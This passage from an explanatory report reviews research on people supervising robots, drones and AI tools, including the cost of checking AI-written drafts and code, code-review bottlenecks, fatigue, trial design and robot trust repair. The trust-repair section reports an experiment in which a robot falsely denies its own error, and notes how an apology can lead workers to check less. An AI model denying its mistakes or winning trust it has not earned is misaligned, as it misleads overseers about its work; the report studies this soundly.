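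People's attention might still fail at about that point. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) tested 74 people in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* and found that when operators were busier, their lapses in attention kept vehicles waiting longer. This link between busy time and waiting supports the idea behind the rule but does not establish a threshold.

The right limit depends on how much harm a delay causes. A robot arm can stand still for five minutes with the loss of only a few gearboxes, but a drone flying towards a hazard may need help within seconds. The limit also depends on which tasks count as busy time. A drone operator who spends 40% of the time on repairs and most of the rest searching video has little time to spare. A low figure can also be unsafe, because people with too little to do get bored and can lose track of the machines.

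### Search and rescue with and without an operator

If interventions take so much time, a team might do better by leaving the robots alone. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) tested this in 16 real search missions, based on a competition in which robots explore tunnels and caves. In four of the missions, which were hour-long cave runs from an earlier event, operators drove the robots directly for only 3.6% of the time.

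The other 12 missions were a controlled experiment. Two operators, each with about 100 hours of experience, used three or four ground robots to look for 16 objects, such as ropes, helmets and a dummy survivor. Each mission lasted 30 minutes. In half of them, the operator could steer the robots, set their destinations or choose areas for them to explore. In the other half, the robots explored by themselves, but the operator still had to check their reports because the robots' detectors gave many false alarms. Safety staff could stop a robot that was about to cause damage.

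| Course | Operator | Found with operator control | Found without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | Second | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | First | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | Second | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | First | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | Second | 16 | 16 |
| Total | | 90 | 79 |

(The published total without operator control is 81, which apparently includes two objects reported just after time ran out.)

Most of the difference came from one pair of missions. On the second course, an extra obstacle left only a narrow gap, and the autonomous robots failed to explore beyond it. An operator could have driven a robot through or given it a destination on the other side. In the other five pairs, operator control added only four objects. The operators therefore helped most when the robots got stuck and could not recover on their own.

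However, both operators rated mental demand, time pressure and effort higher when they could intervene. They also took longer to look at a new detection (an average of 103 seconds, compared with 68 when the robots explored alone) and then to submit it (101 seconds, compared with 31). Steering the robots probably delayed this work, but the operators always did the controlled mission first, so they may have been quicker the second time because they knew the course.

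In interviews, the two operators described an urge to intervene that did not always depend on whether the robots needed help. One wanted to step in more often when he was in a bad mood after trouble with the robots, and he found it frustrating to watch them do the wrong thing. In an earlier cave run, operators who did not trust the robots had taken control and made them roll over, damaging the hardware. After watching the autonomous missions, the other operator concluded it was best to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason" to intervene.

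One of the two operators also said he could not tell that a robot's motor had failed until he turned to that robot and saw that it had not moved. An alert would have shortened this wait, which was the main kind of delay in the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell. The other operator said that the system's unreliability increased the operator's stress, especially for someone who also had to get the robots running. Because there were only two operators, and both knew the system very well, their comments are useful mainly as explanations of what might go wrong elsewhere.

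### Letting the machines decide more

Supervisors can also save time if each decision takes less work. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) had 41 people use four simulated drones to search for soldiers, classify the soldiers as friendly, neutral or enemy, and choose a safe route for a convoy. Each person flew four five-minute missions, each at a different level of autonomy. The drones were about 92% reliable at every level.

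| Level | What the drones did | Targets correctly identified | Distress score | Workload (0–100) | People who chose the wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Found targets | 84.3% | 10.1 | 61.2 | 4 |
| Advice | Also suggested a classification | 85.0% | 10.6 | 60.8 | 0 |
| Consent | Filled in the classification for the person to confirm | 89.1% | 7.4 | 54.0 | 1 |
| Veto | Classified targets without waiting for approval | 88.5% | 8.0 | 52.6 | 2 |

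People performed better, and reported less stress and workload, at the consent and veto levels than with advice or manual work. Advice gave no significant benefit over manual work, probably because people still had to examine each picture and enter the answer themselves. The numbers who chose the wrong route are too small to compare.

People's workload was lower, but they left a larger share of the wrong labels uncorrected as the drones took over more of the classification. This share was largest at the veto level. The workload may have been lower partly because people checked less. Some people disliked the veto level because they only reviewed decisions the drones had already made.

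A reliability of 92% also meant frequent errors for the person supervising. At the three higher levels, the drones missed two targets and mislabelled two in each five-minute mission, an average of one error every 75 seconds. People could overlook these errors and carry on, whereas a stopped robot stays stopped until someone repairs it. Rebensky and colleagues kept reliability the same throughout, so the experiment shows how the division of work affects stress and workload, but not how much a lower error rate would have helped.

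### Whether distrust spreads between machines

One bad machine can use up most of a supervisor's time. Suppose one of the four robot arms fails 15 times an hour and the other three fail three times each. The 24 repairs take 48 minutes. If the worker loses trust in all four arms and inspects each of the good ones for 30 seconds every five minutes, the inspections add 18 minutes, bringing the total to 66 minutes of work in every hour.

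Researchers call this spread of distrust the contagion effect or the pull-down effect. In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, Mator and Piper cite a 2009 study by Keller and Rice in which errors by unreliable parts of a system lowered people's trust in the reliable parts.

*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which Joseph Lyons, Mator and colleagues looked for the same effect in 13 experienced fighter pilots. The pilots sat in a realistic cockpit simulator and monitored four drones in each of six scenarios. In four scenarios, one drone lagged behind the formation before correcting itself. Pilots who did not report the error within 20 seconds heard about it over the headset. At the end of each scenario, each pilot chose one drone to attack a target on the ground.

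The unreliable drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other three. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no significant difference either. But the pilots reported a higher workload for the unreliable drone than for the reliable ones, so one unreliable machine can add work even if people keep trusting the rest.

The pilots' experience may explain why the result differs from Keller and Rice's, but the experiment did not include novices. The error was also mild, and the pilots always learned which drone had made it. A factory worker who finds a wrong gear in a shared tray may not know which arm put it there, and would then have reason to doubt all of them. With 13 pilots, the experiment could also have missed a moderate spread of distrust. Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to replicate the result in other settings.

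## When checking and correcting AI work costs more than doing it

A language model can draft a client's report in a minute, but the office worker responsible for it may need most of an hour to check it. The model saves time only if checking and correcting the draft takes less time than writing the report without the model. Several recent studies have measured whether language models save programmers time.

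### Why a draft is harder to check than an alarm

An alarm is easier to check than an AI-written draft because the operator has only one thing to verify and usually knows where to look. A drone operator can stop checking a mark on an image after seeing that it is on a shadow. A draft may contain a wrong figure, an invented source or a conclusion that doesn't follow, or it may leave out something important. Nothing shows readers where the errors are, and there may be more after they find one. Computer code has the same problem, although programmers can run it and catch some errors with automatic tests.

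Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, calls the effort of checking and correcting AI work the "verification burden" in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026). She links the term to a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems and traces the problem to a dilemma David Woods described in 1985, in which automation takes over authority in practice but the person is still responsible for the result.

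According to Feigh, people generally know when something they are writing is good enough, but a checker has to decide what to check, how, and when to stop. Finding an error starts another round of correcting and rechecking. Checking can also be discouraging, because an hour's work may reveal only that nothing was wrong. That discouragement is another reason people miss errors when a machine is usually right. Feigh also cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies in which people remembered what they had produced far better than what they had only read, so a person who checks a draft may know it less well than its writer.

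The press article *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) exaggerated Feigh's argument, presenting it as evidence that errors were wiping out all of AI's productivity gains. Feigh writes that AI can improve productivity but that checking often offsets the gains, and that the research does not establish a universal verification "tax".

### When using AI saves time

A simple model shows when the gains outweigh the burden. Using AI saves time if

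time to ask + time to check + error rate × time to repair < time to do the job by hand

The error rate here is the share of drafts that need repair, and the repair time includes checking the repair. The break-even error rate, above which the worker would be faster without AI, is

(time by hand − time to ask − time to check) / time to repair

Suppose a report takes 60 minutes to write by hand. Asking the model takes 5 minutes, checking the draft takes 20 and repairing a bad one takes 50. Using the model saves time on average if fewer than (60 − 5 − 20) / 50 = 70% of its drafts are bad. If checking takes 45 minutes, this break-even error rate drops to 20%.

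These numbers hold only if the worker catches every error. If the 20-minute check misses 40% of errors and each missed error adds 200 minutes later, the average error adds 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 200 = 110 minutes. The break-even rate is then 35 / 110 = 32%. Even a low error rate per figure can produce that many bad drafts. If each of a report's 40 figures has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 33% of drafts will contain at least one wrong figure.

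How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm an undetected error does. The table shows the average total time per report when 10% of drafts contain an error, assuming the 45-minute check catches every error.

| | Missed error costs 200 minutes | Missed error costs 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft, no check | 25 min | 105 min |
| AI draft, 20-minute check | 36 min | 68 min |
| AI draft, 45-minute check | 55 min | 55 min |
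| By hand | 60 min | 60 min |

Not checking at all is fastest when missed errors cause fairly little delay. When they cause long delays, only the thorough check is faster than writing the report by hand, and it saves just 5 minutes.

The model leaves out the errors people make when they write without AI, and including them would make AI look better. It also treats a minute of checking as no more tiring than a minute of writing.

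### Trials with experienced programmers

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial of AI's effect on working time, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

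Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%.

Feigh cites the trial as evidence that checking slows people down, but the trial compared work with and without AI and did not vary how much developers checked. Becker and colleagues considered 21 features of the setting that might have contributed to the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards. The developers' experience may also have mattered, because people who know a project well can work quickly by hand, so AI can save them less time.

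METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR's February 2026 update reports a different pattern:

| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks they probably understate the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the developers withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged more developers from taking part. Some participants worked on other things while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

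A reanalysis supports the concern that tasks were missing from the trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI sped up work by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to make much shorter. If developers held back the tasks where they expected the most help, the trial missed some of the largest gains.

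METR then turned to a survey of technical workers, dated May 2026, which had 349 respondents according to the technical publisher O'Reilly. They reported a median threefold increase in their speed and an increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. Developers had badly misjudged their speed in the first trial, which is a good reason not to treat the survey's figures as measurements. METR's own staff knew about that misjudgment, which may be why they reported the smallest gains in value.

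### More code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company counted merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have become part of the product. The researchers analysed company records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

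| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose 2.09 times, but AI may not have caused all of the increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for company-wide changes, they estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when and how much to use AI. The gain was concentrated in newer software, and was small and not statistically significant in older software, which is consistent with the slowdown METR found in mature projects.

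The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't show that the code was as good as before, because developers may miss a defect or fix it without reverting the change.

The extra work fell on reviewers, as the company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its reviewers grew 1.5-fold, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Much of the time saved in writing code may therefore have depended on people checking less of it. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than comparable changes by the same developer.

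The company was a favourable place to use AI, with no limit on spending. Its average monthly bill for one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, a cost that the time model leaves out.

A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), measured how far the extra code led to more finished software. It compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. Using all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, increased commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, but increased the number of projects developers worked on by only 50% and the number of software releases by only 30%.

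Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that still has to happen after the code is written, such as reviewing it and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two had equal weight in a single stage of production, the relationship would be

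output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where 1 is the starting level of each. Doubling the code without adding human effort would raise output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

The researchers also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen across them, though barely in one. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet. The researchers could not measure quality directly and did not cover software that companies write for their own use.

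Review appears to be a bottleneck in many companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. In the time model, these changes correspond to a longer checking time and a higher error rate.

Reviewers may also be examining each line less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations. By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code was 36% of the early 2024 figure for all code. For code with no detectable AI use, it was 46% of that figure, so AI may not be the only reason for the decline.

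Companies that sell software tools report worse results than the revert rates He and colleagues found. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, whose review times, bugs and incidents grew several times faster than their output. CircleCI data cited by O'Reilly shows that its customers' automated building and testing of code rose 59%, but the median team's activity of this kind on the main version of the software fell 7%. These changes occurred as AI use spread, but the figures do not establish that AI caused them.

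### Poor work passed to colleagues

An office worker who sends out an unchecked AI draft may spend only 5 minutes on a report that would take 60 by hand. If a colleague then spends 90 minutes finding and fixing the errors, the worker has saved 55 minutes but the team as a whole has lost 35. Researchers use the term "workslop" for work that looks finished but that someone else has to fix. *AI Debt* argues that organisations should therefore measure the time spent by everyone involved, not just the time AI saves its users.

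Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. We can't tell from this figure how often they did so or whether the output was wrong.

The extra work can fall on peers and managers as well as junior staff. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* describes a study in which 40% of workslop passed between people at the same level, 18% went from staff to their managers and 16% went from managers to their staff. A manager who looks only at how quickly each person finishes a draft would miss the time that recipients lose.

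### Whether supervising AI is tiring

Checking AI output may be tiring as well as slow, but most of the evidence is self-reported fatigue. The experiment in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) instead measured workload while people used AI. Twenty computer science students read six short programs, three of them with help from Google's Gemini. They also had a second task competing for their attention, which was to press a button whenever a device on their arm or shoulder vibrated, every 3 to 5 seconds.

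Students responded 11.2% more slowly when they had AI help, although their NASA-TLX ratings did not change. The researchers had excluded the periods when students were typing, because typing itself would have slowed their responses. In a later quiz without AI, students were still 6.9% slower on programs they had read with its help. They did not understand those programs any better, but most scores were close to the maximum, so there was little room for improvement.

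The experiment suggests that ratings can miss extra workload, but it did not measure fatigue. White and colleagues also did not vary how often the AI was wrong, so the extra load may have come from using a chat window while reading. Students may have responded more slowly in the quiz because they were still recovering, or because they had read the program less carefully the first time. Some said they had skimmed the code or read the AI's explanation instead.

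*When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with coding assistants, may provide more direct evidence on fatigue. According to a published review, it measured a hidden burden of verification and linked that burden to stress and fatigue.

**Surveys and interviews.** The best-known survey, by the Boston Consulting Group, led to headlines such as Fortune's *'AI brain fry' is real* (2026). "Brain fry" means mental fatigue from dealing with more AI than a person can cope with. McGraw Hill's *Is AI Productivity Prompting Burnout?* (2026) reports that about one in seven of some 1,500 workers had experienced it. People who supervised several AI agents reported 12% more fatigue, according to The Daily Perspective's *The Hidden Cost of AI* (2026).

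The survey does not prove that supervising AI caused the fatigue, because people with demanding jobs may also use more AI agents. George Mason University's *AI and the Rise of Cognitive Overload* (2026) suggests that rising productivity expectations also contribute. Some ways of using AI can help reduce burnout, according to a summary of Harvard Business Review's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), the article that presented the survey.

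Interviews help explain why people feel tired. An engineer in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described working harder with AI because they had to check the result "line by line" and were accountable for it. In *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026), 310 participants reported mental strain from processing AI output and repeatedly checking it. But developers in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) said routine coding now took less effort, even though checking made up more of their work.

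Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, polled more than 1,100 developers. *Agentic Fatigue and the Verification Gap* (2026) reports that 96% of them did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always checked it before saving it to a project. Despite the article's title, Sonar did not measure fatigue, and it has a commercial interest in the problem. Accounting Today cites a figure from the accounting software company Sage of 15 or more hours a week spent verifying information and correcting errors. Sage did not measure fatigue either.

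### What newer models change

METR measured its 19% slowdown with AI tools that are now far out of date, so it is not a valid estimate of how current models affect a programmer's speed. The data from He and colleagues end in April 2026, so they cover models up to Claude Opus 4.6 but not the stronger ones that followed.

For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), METR randomly assigned participants to Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and allowed them eight hours of their own working time to make an AI training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group without AI, so it does not show how much time either model saved. The task also had an unusually clear measure of success, because a computer can time a script.

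Better models leave fewer errors to repair, but they save less time if people still have to check everything. In the earlier example with a 45-minute check, even a model that never made a mistake would save only 10 minutes of the 60. With a 20-minute check, it would save 35.

Newer models can also take on longer jobs, where there is more time to save. Suppose a job takes eight hours by hand, while with AI it takes 20 minutes to write the request, two hours to check the draft and three hours to repair it. Even if every draft needed repair, the job would take 5 hours and 20 minutes with AI, saving 2 hours and 40 minutes. But if nobody on the team could have done the job by hand, they may also be unable to tell whether the AI has done it properly.

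## Running a trial and deciding what to change

An organisation cannot tell from published experiments whether a particular team should use a particular machine, because the result depends on the machine, the people and their other work. It has to run its own trial. Suppose it is deciding whether drone operators should use the detector on four-hour shifts.

The trial should compare the operators alone, the detector alone and the two together on the same cases. Recorded flights in a simulator work well because staff can find out beforehand where every vehicle is. Operators might remember a flight they have already seen, so the trial needs two sets of recordings of similar difficulty. Half the operators use the detector with the first set and work alone with the second, and the other half do the reverse. Within each half, some start with the detector and some without it, so that practice does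 not favour either condition. Staff then run the detector alone on both sets.

Vehicles should be about as rare in the recordings as in real flights, and the detector should make its normal errors. Adding vehicles would make a larger share of the detector's marks correct, which would give operators more reason to check them. Operators should also steer and answer the radio as usual, and work a full shift, because fatigue may not appear in a 20-minute test.

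People need practice before the measurements begin. In Schuler's drone simulation, one group used a 70% reliable aid without knowing its accuracy in advance. Their average score rose from 235 in the first 25 trials to 276 in the last 25, so a short test would have understated what they could do. But their accuracy after an alarm fell from 84% to 77% as they gave more attention to the tracking task. The total score didn't reflect this drop, which is a good reason to score each task separately.

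The trial should keep separate records of:

- trust, by asking operators every hour how many of the next 100 marks will be vehicles
- use, by logging which marks operators check, accept or ignore
- workload and fatigue, by asking operators to rate both every hour
- results, by counting vehicles found, false reports, steering errors and the detector errors that nobody corrected.

Before the first session, the organisation should write down how many operators will take part, what result would justify using the detector and, if the trial involves real flights, how much harm would end it early. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good raises the chance of a false positive. If the detector made no difference, testing the results at five evenly spaced points, using the usual 5% significance level each time, would still give about a 14% chance of finding a "significant" effect.

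### A worked example

In this invented trial, ten operators each work one four-hour shift with the detector and one without it. Every hour contains 1,000 objects, 20 of them vehicles, so the ten operators together have 200 vehicles to find per hour in each condition. As in the earlier example, the detector marks 18 of the 20 vehicles and 98 other objects.

The organisation decides in advance to adopt the detector for full shifts if it passes two tests. Operators must find at least as many vehicles with it as without it over the whole shift, and the percentage they find must not be more than 5 points lower with it in any single hour.

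| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Whole shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles found without the detector | 148 | 144 | 140 | 136 | 568 |
| Vehicles found with the detector | 162 | 156 | 146 | 116 | 580 |
| Difference | +14 | +12 | +6 | −20 | +12 |
| Marks checked | 90% | 87% | 81% | 66% | 81% |
| Marks per 100 that operators expect to be vehicles | 35 | 22 | 17 | 15 | – |
| Workload without the detector (0–100) | 50 | 52 | 53 | 53 | 52 |
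| Workload with the detector (0–100) | 60 | 63 | 66 | 59 | 62 |
| Fatigue without the detector (0–10) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Fatigue with the detector (0–10) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | – |

With the detector, operators find 72.5% of the vehicles over the whole shift, compared with 71% without it, so the detector passes the first test. In the last hour, they find 58% with it and 68% without it, so it fails the second test. Anyone who reported only the whole-shift average would probably recommend the detector.

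Because the trial had only ten operators, the organisation should check that one or two of them did not cause this result. In the last hour, the individual differences were −4, −3, −3, −3, −2, −2, −2, −1, 0 and 0 vehicles out of 20. Eight operators did worse with the detector and none did better. The 95% confidence interval for the average loss runs from about 5 to 15 percentage points.

The trust and workload ratings would not have revealed the problem. By the last hour, operators expect 15 marks in 100 to be vehicles, which is almost exactly right. Their workload rating has fallen from its peak, probably because they have stopped checking a third of the marks.

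The detector alone finds 720 of the 800 vehicles, but it also marks 3,920 other objects. It can't be used alone here because a person has to confirm every report. Operators using the detector missed 220 vehicles, but it had marked 164 of them, so making it more sensitive would do little good. Operators need fewer marks, or marks that are easier to check.

The organisation decides not to use the detector on four-hour shifts. In the first three hours, operators found 464 vehicles with it and 432 without it, so three-hour shifts look promising. Covering 12 hours would take four operators instead of three, though. The organisation chose the three-hour limit after seeing the results, so it needs to confirm the limit in a second trial. Switching the detector off after three hours might not work as well, because by then operators are more tired than they would have been without it. To find out whether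 the detector's errors caused the extra fatigue, the second trial would also need to include a version that makes fewer errors.

### Changing what operators see

Changing the alert threshold is usually the easiest remedy. With the high threshold from the earlier example, the detector would mark 34 objects an hour instead of 116, but these would include only 14 of the 20 vehicles instead of 18. If each check takes 10 seconds, that saves almost 14 minutes an hour. In the last hour of the trial, operators found an average of fewer than 12 vehicles each, so the team could still find more if operators checked all the remaining marks. Where marks are easy to check, lowering the threshold may work better.

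Another remedy is to show people how likely the machine is to be right. Du and colleagues tested this in 2020 using the same drone simulation as Schuler, who later reanalysed their data. Sixty people used an aid that was 74% reliable in one block of 50 trials and 90% reliable in another. A third of them knew the aid's overall reliability, a third its hit rate and correct rejection rate, and a third its predictive values. These are the results for the second half of each block:

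| Information given | Silences accepted without checking (74% aid) | Total score (74% aid) | Total score (90% aid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 49% | 265 | 297 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 36% | 256 | 285 |
| Predictive values | 85% | 278 | 309 |

When the 74% reliable aid was silent, it was right 92% of the time. Only the people who saw the predictive values knew this, so they could safely skip checking for threats when the aid was silent and spend their time on the tracking task. The others often checked for threats that were not there.

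Schuler then tested whether showing people an aid's predictive values helps more than giving them no information. The 78 participants used an aid whose alerts were right 67% of the time and whose silences were right 75% of the time. One group saw these figures as percentages, another saw them as frequencies, such as "67 out of 100", and a third did not see them. The first two groups seemed to settle into a way of using the aid sooner than the third, but total scores did not differ significantly. Everyone learned the right answer after each trial, so the third group could work out the figures from experience. Showing the figures might help more in a workplace where people rarely learn whether an alert was true, but this experiment did not test that.

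Telling people that one machine is less accurate can also make them check the others more. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (De Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people supervised four drones. When one drone's target reports were only 70% accurate and the other three drones were perfect, people who knew each drone's accuracy made better decisions than people who did not. But they also checked the three perfect drones more often than people who knew that all four were perfect.

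A graded alarm gives the likelihood for each alert instead of an average for all of them. Schuler cites research going back to 1988 that suggests graded alarms can work better than simple ones. The drone detector could show a red mark for objects above the high threshold and a yellow mark for those between the original threshold and the high one:

| Mark | Number per hour | Vehicles among them | Share that are vehicles |
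|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 34 | 14 | 41% |
| Yellow | 82 | 4 | 5% |

A busy operator could check the red marks first and leave the yellow ones for a quiet moment. Marking in red and yellow takes little extra work if the detector already calculates a score. But the yellow marks could still distract people, just as they annoyed the air traffic controllers who used the old Conflict Probe.

Explaining the machine's reasoning can make its output quicker to check, as Gegoff and colleagues found with their vehicle adviser. But an explanation takes time to read, and a convincing one can make a wrong answer more persuasive. A trial should therefore compare how often people accept wrong output with and without the explanation.

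### Changing what the machine does

If most errors come from one type of case, the organisation can stop using the machine for those cases. Suppose 80 of the detector's 98 false alarms per hour occur over towns, where it also marks 7 of the 8 vehicles there. Switching it off over towns would cut the marks per hour from 116 to 29 and raise the share that are vehicles from 15.5% to 38%. Operators would then have to search the towns unaided. They would also need a clear signal that the detector is off, or they might take the absence of marks to mean no vehicles are present.

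Some machines can flag unfamiliar cases themselves, but this does not guarantee better results. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues had 130 people correct a model that labelled pictures as cats or dogs. Each screen had 15 pictures, including five with wrong labels and a yellow border to show the model's low confidence. Half the participants saw wrong labels on cats and dogs, while the rest saw them on other animals, such as squirrels, which the model could not recognise.

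People who saw the other animals felt they understood the model better and decided faster, but they corrected fewer errors. Harris and colleagues had expected them to correct more. The two groups had to make different corrections, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, how well people felt they understood the machine was a poor guide to how well they worked with it.

Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does according to the situation or the person's state. For example, it might take over steering when an operator becomes overloaded and hand it back later. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies and found moderate benefits compared with fixed automation or manual work:

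| Measure | Improvement (Hedges' g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | not given |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

Systems that responded to the operator's state, such as high workload, did best, and those that stepped in when performance dropped did worst. Some people using the second kind worried that the machine would take over as soon as they faltered. In experiments by Sauer and colleagues that Johnson cites, this kind of system sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety.

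These figures are weak evidence for any particular system because they are approximate and Johnson does not give the results of the individual studies. The comparison also includes manual work, so some of the benefit may come from having any automation at all. The drawbacks include the need for sensors and confusion about who is in control. People may also lose skills, but only two of the studies tested how well people worked by hand afterwards. One found no difference and the other found a slight decline.

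Adaptive automation also depends on the machine being able to do the extra work. If the drone detector sent its own reports whenever the operator was tired, it would send 98 false ones an hour. Hiding the yellow marks at those times would be safer.

If none of these changes brings the team up to the level of people working alone, the organisation should withdraw the machine, though it may have to retrain people first, since their skills may have faded. It can keep running the machine in the background, without showing anyone its output, to find out cheaply whether a later version is good enough for another trial.

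### Apologies, explanations and promises

Designers can also try to win back people's trust after an error. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, tested four ways for a robot to do this. The task took place in a virtual warehouse, which Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, describes in more detail. The robot picked up boxes, and the person checked each serial number before the robot put the box on a conveyor belt. Three times, the robot brought the wrong box and then made a statement. In an earlier version of the experiment, the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots who goof* gives the wording of these statements:

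| Strategy | What the robot said |
|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box" |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong" |
| Explanation | "I see that was the wrong serial number" |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box" |

After three errors, no strategy fully restored people's belief in the robot's ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did restore the belief that it meant well, and denials did worst on every measure. People's remaining doubts about the robot's ability seem reasonable, since three of the ten boxes it had just brought were wrong.

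Esterwood notes that the experiment measured trustworthiness only once, so it does not show whether the statements worked after the first error. *When Robots Say No* (2025) adds that trust may not have had time to recover between errors. In a related experiment that measured trust after each error, the statements made a significant difference only after the second error.

The overall evidence suggests that a machine's statements meant to repair trust after an error do little. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports on a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the average benefit over saying nothing was, in Esterwood's words, "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

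Some individual studies are more encouraging. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that explaining an error restored every aspect of trustworthiness it measured. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), which also used repeated failures, found that offering compensation worked best.

Admitting an error may matter most when the person might otherwise have to work out what happened. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved six puzzles with a robot that failed in three of them. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure and did not change significantly after that. When the robot failed to grasp a piece or put it in the wrong place, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the problem. A vague apology that asked the person to make any necessary fixes did about as well as an exact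 explanation followed by a correction. When the robot froze for 15 seconds, acknowledging it made no significant difference.

Promising to do better is riskier. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one experiment in which a promise restored more trust than an explanation, and another in which a robot that broke its promise lost more trust than one that had said nothing. A robot should therefore make this promise only if someone has fixed the fault.

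Restoring trust can do harm if the machine still makes errors. Suppose a robot arm brings a factory worker 50 gears an hour, one of them wrong. Checking every gear takes 5 minutes an hour. If a friendly apology from the robot persuades the worker to check only half of them, one wrong gear gets through every two hours on average. If each one takes 40 minutes to rework, the worker saves 2.5 minutes of checking an hour but loses 20 minutes to rework. The apology has made the team slower, even though a trust questionnaire would show an improvement.

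De Visser and colleagues therefore recommend repairing trust only when people trust a machine too little, and lowering their expectations when they trust it too much. In the worked example, operators' estimates of the detector were right by the last hour, so their trust didn't need repair. Repair makes more sense when people still avoid a machine after an engineer has fixed a fault in it. Showing them the machine's recent results would then be better than an apology, because it gives them a reason to change their minds.

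### Signs of trouble after the trial

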